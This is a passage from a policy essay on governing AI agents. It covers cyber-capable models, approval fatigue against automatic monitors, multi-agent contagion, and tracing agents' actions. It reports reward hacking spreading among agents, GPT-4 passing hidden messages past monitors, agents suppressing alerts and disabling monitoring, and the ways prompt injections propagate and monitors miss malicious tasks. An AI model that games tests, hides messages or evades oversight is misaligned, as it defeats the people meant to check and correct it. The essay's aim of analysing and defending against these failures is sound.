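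The strictest option is to withhold the model from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. AISI found that the model solved 73% of expert-level security tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

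In June Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The earlier restriction had given defenders about two months, which is enough time to repair important programs but not for every small firm to install the repairs.

A developer can also release two versions of a model. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer security requests, but only to approved security professionals, whom it continues to monitor. Vetting customers helps because an honest tester and a thief may ask for the same thing. The attackers in Anthropic's report had claimed to work for legitimate security firms. A model has no good way to check such a claim, but a company can ask for evidence before it opens an account. However, the NCSC says some attackers now buy access from illegal resellers,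 and strict checks can shut out honest defenders who lack a large employer to vouch for them.

For everyone else, OpenAI relies partly on refusals. It reports that, in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to talk it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. However, an attacker can keep trying until OpenAI closes the account.

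Tian and colleagues asked four AI models to monitor the agents in their study and flag malicious tasks. On average, the monitors caught 77% of the malicious computer tasks, compared with about 94% of the requests for harmful text. A harmful paragraph is usually recognisable by itself, whereas copying a folder of photographs may be a backup or a theft. The 77% covers only malicious tasks, so it does not show how often the monitors would wrongly flag legitimate ones. An attacker can also spread the work over several conversations, and OpenAI says it has improved its safeguards' ability to consider more than one conversation.

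Withholding tools from malicious users is difficult. A developer can leave the terminal out of its own chat product, but outside programmers can add tools, as AutoGPT showed. The most useful tool for an attacker is often the ability to run code, which spies exploited in 2025, according to Stein. Programmers also need this ability for ordinary work. Stein sees more promise in monitoring specialised tools, such as programs that guess passwords. A sudden rise in downloads of agent versions of these tools could be an early sign that criminals are adopting them.

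### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls work once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model on a private computer, connect it to any tool and remove its training to refuse. The developer can't monitor its use, close an account or take the model back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of two such models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again a few times.

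The protection that remains is a delay. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On general benchmarks the gap is shorter still, at 93 days in early December by the calculation of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

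In July 2026, AISI was unsure whether open-weight models would reproduce the large advances that closed models had made that spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) largely answered that question. On three new simulated networks, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. Neither could complete AISI's hardest network. If the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, by about May or June 2027.

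Open-weight models are also cheap to run. In AISI's July tests, a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though neither open model got as far as Opus. Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on a web browser for about $1,000 each.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. A firm can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, and researchers can study it in ways that closed models don't allow. But developers of closed models should expect their access controls to last only months, and use that time to help others fix the flaws the model can find.

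The NCSC says ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly all the agent attacks it has seen. The attacks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, though future attack software may be quieter. The invoice firm can reduce its risk by installing updates promptly and deleting old passwords and access keys, because an agent can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

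## Whether people can supervise what agents do

A person always has a chance to check a static model's answer before using it, but whoever deploys an agent has to decide when a person will look at its work. The firm with the invoice agent has five options, which it can combine:

- The agent asks before each action, such as opening a file or making a payment.
- The agent writes a plan, and once a person has approved it, carries it out without asking again.
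- A program reviews each action, lets the safe ones through and refers doubtful ones to a person.
- The agent works alone, and a person checks a sample of its work afterwards.
- A person watches the agent and stops it if something looks wrong.

### Seven practices from 2023

OpenAI published an early list of such safeguards in 2023, before agents were in wide use. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, proposed seven:

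1. Evaluate whether the agent is suitable for the task.
2. Constrain its action space, and require a person's approval for some actions.
3. Give it sensible default behaviour, such as asking when it is unsure what the user wants.
4. Make its reasoning legible to people.
5. Monitor it automatically.
6. Make its actions traceable to someone accountable, for example through logs and identifiers.
7. Make sure people can interrupt it.

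Today's products use most of these, but they have shifted from approval towards automatic monitoring. Claude Code is the clearest example. By default, it used to request approval for every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Since August 2026, new sessions on most subscription plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the actions instead. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

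Monitoring may become less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### How often people say no

People who face too many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve (approval fatigue). Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

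A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. If one action in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.8% of actions. Users' settings are better evidence of how closely they supervise. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

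Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of a routine one, though approving it did nothing. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

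The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers because they weren't working on their own projects. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Still, a check that misses about six out of seven blatant dangers would need to improve a great deal before a firm could rely on it.

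People take more interest in plans than in individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of the requests. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may prefer another approach, but they show that people read plans. A plan is also easier to judge than a command, because it describes the purpose of the work in ordinary language. However, an agent may depart from its plan when something unexpected happens, unless software enforces the plan, as CaMeL does.

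### An agent that takes 300 actions an hour

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions an hour and asks permission for each. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each request will be busy for 50 minutes an hour, which leaves little reason to use an agent. Spending two seconds on each takes only ten minutes, but the reviewer can do little more than glance at each request, including the one in 500 that is harmful.

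Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At that rate the agent would take 6,000 actions a week, 12 of them harmful. A reviewer who approved 97% of requests and chose the other 3% at random would stop one harmful action about every three weeks. The catch rates from Anthropic's experiment give these results:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions caught, out of 12 | Let through |
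|---|---|---|
| Person early in a session (17%) | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Average person in the experiment (13.6%) | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| Person after 50 or more prompts (5%) | 0.6 | 11.4 |
| Auto mode (89%) | 10.7 | 1.3 |

At 300 requests an hour, the reviewer reaches the fiftieth request after ten minutes, so the third row probably applies to most of the working week. The example is harsher than real life in one respect, because most real errors are much less serious than the commands in the experiment and many are easy to undo.

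Low catch rates also occur outside programming. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's figures, cites a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues. People using an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to warn them about, while people working without an aid missed 3%. The post also cites a 2026 analysis of more than 11,000 reviews of agent-written code. As reviewers gained experience with the agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines.

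### Leaving people the doubtful cases

Automatic review can make human attention more useful by reducing the number of actions a person has to check. An early version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. In the example above, that would be about 24 false alarms a week, alongside about 11 correct blocks. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see about 35 a week instead of 6,000. Almost one in three would be harmful, instead of one in 500, which would give the reviewer a reason to read carefully.

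Auto mode rarely makes these referrals. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. The product returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The remaining danger comes from actions that automatic review lets through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's staff wanted, the early version of the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work, for example, may or may not want it to overwrite the project's history. That is a good question to refer to the user, who could answer it in a moment.

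Asking people to approve every command in addition to using auto mode would add little. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode had allowed, so combining the two checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The result might be better if people saw only doubtful cases, though the experiment did not test this.

Evidence from real use also favors automatic review over manual approval, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. Automatic review also has to withstand people who set out to defeat it, as the researcher wunderwuzzi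 did. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Whether experienced users supervise less

People who use agents a lot may supervise them differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions and about a million tool calls made through the company's service for outside developers, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

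More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

This is plausible for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works. But the figures are averages over many people, so the experienced users who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt, and some may not be watching at all. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

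People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions were mainly meant to get the work done properly. They show that somebody was paying attention, but not that this person would have noticed a dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones.

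A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the million tool calls, though Anthropic considers this an upper bound because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Involvement was less common in complex work, where agents tend to have more to decide, than in the simplest tasks (67% of calls compared with 87%). One practical reason, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), is that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

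Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognises its own uncertainty, but an agent that is confidently wrong or has been taken over by a hostile email won't ask.

### Stopping an agent in time

If a person needs a minute to understand what is going wrong, an agent that takes 300 actions an hour will have taken five more. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene. A stop button is most useful against harm that builds up gradually, such as a long break-in or a series of wrong payments.

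Supervision also requires a person or program to be watching. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests until it had made several changes, including monitoring test runs as they happened (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

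Stopping an agent can itself do damage. If the clerk halts the invoice agent after it has paid a bill but before it has recorded the payment, the next run may pay the bill again. The harness should be able to finish or reverse the current step before it stops, and show the clerk which it did.

### Widening autonomy in stages

Supervision doesn't have to stay the same for the life of a product. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. It covers only mild to moderate acne and topical treatments, and more serious cases go to a doctor, as Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports. The company's plan, described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), has three stages:

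| Stage | What the AI does | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Proposes a prescription | Two doctors independently approve every one before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | Issues the prescription | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | Issues the prescription | A 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor |

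The system can move to the next stage only if it agrees with the doctors 95% of the time, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state consents in writing. The first stage lasts at least four weeks, so the doctors will see about five patients per working day on average. At that pace they can consider each case properly, unlike a programmer facing 300 prompts an hour.

During the first stage, the doctors' approval rate also measures how reliable the system is, but only if they reach their own conclusions. If they see the AI's prescription first and are used to it being right, they could approve it out of habit, which would raise the rate. The number of patients also limits how well the safety target can be tested. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 500 patients, the limit is about 0.6%.

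Sampling is meant to show whether the error rate is rising, and a 10% sample can do that even though it will miss nine out of ten individual errors. Those misses are acceptable in the pilot because acne is rarely urgent and a doctor can usually stop an unsuitable cream, but the same schedule would be reckless for a drug whose first dose could kill.

Utah had already used stages for an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. Doctors were to review its first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objected to the system. He told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate oversight by a doctor put patients at risk, because medicine also involves judgement, context and accountability.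 The stages partly address his objection, since doctors reduce their oversight only after the system has proved reliable. But they don't address his point about context, because a doctor who reviews a form and some photographs may miss the same thing the AI missed.

Anthropic advises governments not to require a person's approval for every action, arguing that such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its own data on coding agents support this, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people who must approve everything will start approving things without checking them. But the temporary approval requirement in Utah's pilot is sensible, because qualified people review only a small number of important decisions.

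### Where approval works

Approval works best for actions that are rare, costly to reverse and easy for the reviewer to check. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. An agent taking 300 actions an hour would, at that rate, take two or three irreversible ones, and a person could give each of them a few minutes. For frequent technical commands, approval is mostly a formality. The invoice firm might divide its agent's work like this:

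| What the agent wants to do | Suitable supervision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an email or look up an order | No approval, but limited access | There are too many requests to read, and nearly all are harmless |
| Run a command to repair the firm's software | Automatic review, inside a sandbox | Few clerks could judge the effect from the command |
| Pay a listed supplier a small, expected amount | A spending cap, then a sample afterwards | The possible loss is small |
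| Correct hundreds of ledger entries | Approval of the plan, then a test on a copy | A clerk can judge the purpose but not every entry |
| Pay into a new account | Approval every time | It is rare and hard to reverse, and the clerk can phone the supplier |

The wording of a request affects whether the clerk can judge it. A message that says "Approve payment to paper supplier?" doesn't show that the account number has changed, while one that puts the new number next to last month's makes the change obvious. The harness should take the new number from the payment request and the old one from the firm's records, because a hijacked agent could write a reassuring summary. The firm can also do what Anthropic did and occasionally insert a false request, with the payment disabled, to check whether the clerk is still reading them.

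## What changes when many agents act at once

Developers mostly test agents one at a time, and most safeguards limit or monitor a single agent, but some failures appear only when agents interact. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give an example from a driving simulation. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers move to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move to the left. Each copy drove correctly by its own rules, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

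### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as in the driving simulation.
- Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. In one test, language models shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.
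- Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although they should compete. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

These failures can happen even when every agent works as intended. A pricing agent that learns not to undercut its rival is doing what its owner wants, at the customers' expense. Training each agent to serve its user well therefore doesn't prevent conflict or collusion.

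### The same fault in every copy

Suppose 10,000 firms use the same invoice agent, and each firm's agent has a 1% chance of paying a bill twice in any month. If the errors are independent, about 100 firms pay twice in a typical month, and their banks and suppliers can correct the payments. Now suppose the error comes from a flaw that every copy shares, which a new invoice format might trigger. If the monthly chance is still 1%, all 10,000 firms pay twice in the same month about once every eight years, and none do in the other months.

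Both cases average 100 double payments a month, and each firm faces the same 1% risk. A firm that tests only its own agent cannot tell which case it is in, but the difference matters a great deal to a bank.

Real agents fall somewhere in between, because firms give them different instructions and tools. Different brands of agent may also share flaws, since many run on the same few models and developers train those models on overlapping data. For the same reason, a firm may gain less than it expects by having a second copy of a model check the first.

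### Agents that react to each other

In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million by responding to each other. Suppose one program always charges 25% more than the other, which always charges 2% less than the first. Each round multiplies the price by 1.25 × 0.98, or 1.225, so a $50 book passes $24 million after about 65 rounds. Either rule would be harmless against a seller with a fixed price.

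Speed makes feedback loops between programs harder to stop. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, though they did not cause it. Today's agents are much more complex than those programs and might notice that $24 million is an absurd price for a textbook, but they might still miss a loop in which every step looks reasonable.

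### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

A prompt injection can spread if it tells the agent to pass it on. Whether it does depends on how many other agents each hijacked agent hijacks in turn:

*new hijacked agents per hijacked agent* = *agents contacted* × *attack success rate*

If each compromised agent writes to 50 others and the attack works on 1% of them, each compromises 0.5 more on average, and the attack dies out after reaching an average of about two agents, including the first. At a success rate of 3%, that number rises to 1.5, and the attack can keep growing until few new agents are left to compromise. An attack success rate that one firm could tolerate may therefore be too high for a well-connected group. Shared models make this worse, because an attack that works on one copy will often work on others.

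Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of hijacked agents doubles each round, for example, 20 rounds are enough to reach a million.

Ordinary errors can also build up as agents pass text along. When GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth version.

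### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on bad habits. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six frontier models. Vaid recorded each experiment's design and predictions before running it.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem. In some experiments, the agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted and whether each submission was accepted or rejected.

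Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated in a further experiment, which varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
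| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Agents could also start cheating without an example. When lone agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that weren't told this and had an empty team record.

Some agents copied a cheat even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. The test was faulty and every honest solution failed it, so even a rejected cheat showed agents a way to pass.

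Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. Some of the cheating may also come from seeing honest work fail. In a separate experiment, agents cheated 14% of the time after seeing six honest teammates fail, but never when the record was empty.

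The results are strong evidence that how an agent behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. They are weaker evidence about models in general, because about 80% of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems, and an agent that copies a trick for passing a bad test might not copy a fraudulent payment.

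### Flooding services built for people

Many services rely on requests taking effort to make. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and let its user choose later. Stein gives the more serious example of agents flooding government websites or emergency phone lines.

Suppose a town has 20,000 residents and its planning office can answer 400 objections a week. When writing an objection takes an evening, perhaps 1% of residents send one in a given week, and the office can answer all 200. If agents make it effortless and 10% send one, the office receives 2,000. Each objection may be genuine and each agent may have sent only one, so no agent's behaviour would look wrong on its own.

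### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in January 2026. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw. The agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility towards humanity, and many people took this as a sign of what large groups of agents would do by themselves.

The most serious failure was Moltbook's unsecured database. The security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that anyone on the internet could read and change it. The database exposed 1.5 million access tokens, enough to take over any account. Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents, but only about 17,000 people owned them, and people could post while posing as agents. Any badly built website could have a database like this, but the agents made it more dangerous because an intruder could have put hostile instructions into posts that thousands of them were reading.

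Li (2026) tried to separate the agents' own posts from those people had prompted in *The Moltbook Illusion*. OpenClaw agents normally wake on a schedule, so evenly spaced posts suggest an agent is acting by itself. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly and 54.8% irregularly, while the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is imperfect evidence, since a technical fault can make an agent's posts irregular and a person can schedule a script to post regularly, but it gives little support to the idea that the agents invented the religion unprompted.

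The remaining activity was mostly dull. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, studied 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days. Most comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and the typical post received its first comment within 34 seconds. More worryingly, accounts published passwords and access keys on the open forum. Brach and colleagues also trained a model on the forum's text to test whether it would harm future models. The model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 37% to 19%, but training on the same amount of text from Reddit, a forum for people, had a similar effect.

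Some material could also have spread from agent to agent. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found wording that might prompt another agent to act in 18.4% of 39,026 posts, and an analysis that Li cites found prompt injections in 2.6% of content. Neither figure measures how many agents acted on this material.

### From small groups to large-scale harm

Stein wrote in early 2026 that structural risks, which arise from deploying agents on a large scale, were still mostly theoretical. The break-in at Hugging Face that July involved hundreds of cooperating agents, but they were all part of one company's test. It showed that agents can do real damage together, but not that separately owned agents would destabilise a market or a public service.

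Stein's example of such harm is an "agent bank run", in which many financial agents withdraw money at once and leave a bank short of cash. The agents wouldn't have to malfunction. If thousands of them look for the best interest rate, and a rival bank raises its rate, each may correctly decide to move its owner's savings. For this to become a crisis, several things would have to be true:

1. Agents control a large share of the bank's deposits.
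2. They can move the money without asking their owners.
3. They respond to the same signal at about the same time.
4. The bank cannot slow the withdrawals or borrow enough cash to cover them.

The third condition is the most plausible because so many agents share a model. The first two are much less certain. Payment tools have multiplied, but this doesn't show how much money agents control or how often they can move it without asking. The fourth depends more on the bank and its regulator than on AI.

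Vaid's experiments don't fill this gap, because they show one agent's example changing another's behaviour when both are working on the same problem, and bank customers' agents don't normally read each other's work. The experiments are most relevant to a company that runs a team of agents on shared files, where other agents could copy one bad shortcut throughout the project. Harm on that scale already seems likely enough to plan for, while a bank run is still only a possibility that regulators should watch for.

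### Safeguards for groups

The simplest way to stop contagion is to give agents fewer chances to influence each other. In the earlier example, cutting each agent's contacts from 50 to 20 would reduce the number of new hijackings from 1.5 to 0.6, and the attack would die out. Agents can also pass on less information. In one of Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that started with an empty record.

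Less communication also means fewer warnings. When honest agents in the 256-agent networks warned the others about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. In the team experiments, warnings worked less well once the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the record didn't say whether the cheat had been accepted. A company should therefore check work with tests the agents can't see before marking it as accepted, as Vaid recommends. Reading the agents' messages also helps, but it may miss hidden ones. In a test that Hammond and colleagues report, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without detection 26% of the time.

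Rate limits work well when a few accounts cause most of the traffic. Moltbook initially had none, and four accounts wrote 32% of all comments. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened, according to Li. A per-account limit would not help the planning office, where every resident sends one objection. The office would need to limit total requests or require a payment for each, as a restaurant does by taking a deposit. Hammond and colleagues suggest charges like those cities use to reduce road traffic. A per-person limit also requires the service to identify whose agent is making each request.

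Using different models keeps one fault from reaching everyone. If the 10,000 firms divided themselves equally among four unrelated models, a flaw in one would affect 2,500 of them. With four models that could fail, failures would be more frequent but smaller, which is usually better for a bank. However, agents with different habits may coordinate badly, as the driving simulation shows. Developers can get some of the same benefit by releasing updates gradually. If 100 firms receive a new version first, a fault that appears immediately will affect only those 100, but one that appears months later will still reach everyone.

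Hammond and colleagues propose interrupting feedback loops with circuit breakers that pause a whole group of agents, like the temporary halt in trading during the 2010 crash.

Developers can find some of these problems before release by testing agents in groups. For the invoice agent, a useful test would connect several hundred copies to simulated suppliers and banks, including some that run on other models. Testers would then send a hostile email to one copy, mark another's bad shortcut as accepted, or change the invoice format for all of them. They should count how many copies fail and how quickly, because an average failure rate would not distinguish 100 separate mistakes from one mistake that every copy makes.

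## Who can trace an agent's actions and who answers for them

An agent can harm people who have never dealt with its developer or owner. Suppose the invoice agent misreads a contact list and sends final demands to 300 strangers, or a thief's agent changes the bank details on a supplier's account page. The victims see only the emails, or a login from a rented server. To stop the agent or recover a loss, they have to find out whose it was. Hugging Face was dealing with its break-in in July before it learned that the agents were OpenAI's.

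An action based on a static model's answer can usually be traced to the person who used the answer, but up to three parties may have contributed to an agent's action. The developer makes the model or the agent product, the deployer puts it into use, and the user gives it instructions. For the invoice agent, these are the AI company, the firm and the clerk.

### Number plates for agents

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, has co-written some of the most detailed proposals for tracing agents' actions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) examined identifiers more closely.

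One proposal is to give an ID to each instance of an agent, roughly one user's running copy with its own history. If 10,000 firms run the same product, a victim learns very little from its name. An aircraft's tail number works in a similar way, identifying one plane and leading to its maintenance record. An agent's ID would include a unique string and attributes such as the company running the agent, its safety tests and any earlier incidents. If the agent created other agents to do part of the work, their IDs could link back to its own.

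Existing identifiers are not enough to trace an agent's actions. Internet addresses change, and several people may share one. A login token works at only one service, so it can't connect an agent's actions there with its actions elsewhere. A request may name the product that sent it, but an attacker can copy that name.

Before relying on an ID, the recipient needs four things to be true:

1. Nobody altered the ID on its way.
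2. It comes from the organisation that claims to have issued it.
3. It belongs to the agent presenting it.
4. The issuer deserves trust.

Encryption and digital signatures can secure the first two. The third requires a link between the ID and each message, or a thief could attach the invoice agent's genuine ID to his own agent. Cryptography can't supply the fourth. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Research from 2009 found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

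An agent's ID does not have to name a person or company. Identity binding is the separate step of verifying a person's or company's identity and linking it to the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it for a legal claim, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

### What the records have to show

Knowing whose agent acted doesn't explain why it acted. For that, an investigator needs activity logs, and no single party is likely to have all of them. If the invoice agent pays the wrong account:

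- The AI company running the model can see the text going in and out, including the web page the agent read.
- The bank has the payment request but not the reason for it.
- The firm has the agent's permissions and the clerk's approvals.
- The website's owner may know what the page contained that day.

These records can disappear quickly. Some AI companies offer business customers a service without logging, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours when Chan and colleagues described it in early 2024. A firm that checks its accounts once a month would usually discover a wrong payment after such logs were gone. It should keep its own log, including a copy of any page that led to a payment, because a thief can change the page afterwards.

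The agent must not be able to edit or delete the log, or the log would be unreliable in the cases that matter most. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that, according to the state attorney general, OpenAI had found that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Well-designed agents could leave better evidence of their actions than people do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can make agents record their activities automatically, which human employees don't do. But a busy agent can produce thousands of entries a week, so investigators need the log to mark the consequential ones, such as payments and changes to permissions.

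### Shared means to contain and reverse actions

Chan and colleagues (2025) compare training an agent to training a driver. They argue that just as roads also need traffic lights and emergency lanes, agents will need equivalents outside the model. The table gives five of their proposals.

| Proposal | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Someone verifies a person's or company's identity and links it to the agent | The personal data may leak |
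| Certification | An auditor checks claims, such as which tools the agent can use | Nobody can yet guarantee an agent's behaviour in general |
| Agent channel | A service gives agents a separate entrance from people | Agents may use the human entrance instead |
| Incident reporting | Victims and other agents can file reports, and someone investigates them | False reports may overwhelm the investigators |
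| Rollback | A bank or other service can undo an agent's action | Some harm is permanent |

A separate channel for agents would help contain an attack that spreads from agent to agent, because a service could close that channel while people kept using the service. Services could attract honest agents to the channel by offering faster access and higher limits.

Rollbacks are useful even if only one bank offers them, whereas an ID has little value until other parties recognise it. But merchants dislike sales that a bank may reverse later. Easy reversals may also make people careless, because if the bank always returned the money, the firm would have less reason to supervise its agent and the developer would have less reason to improve it. Chan and colleagues suggest handling this as insurers do, by charging a premium or making the customer pay part of each loss.

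### The privacy objection

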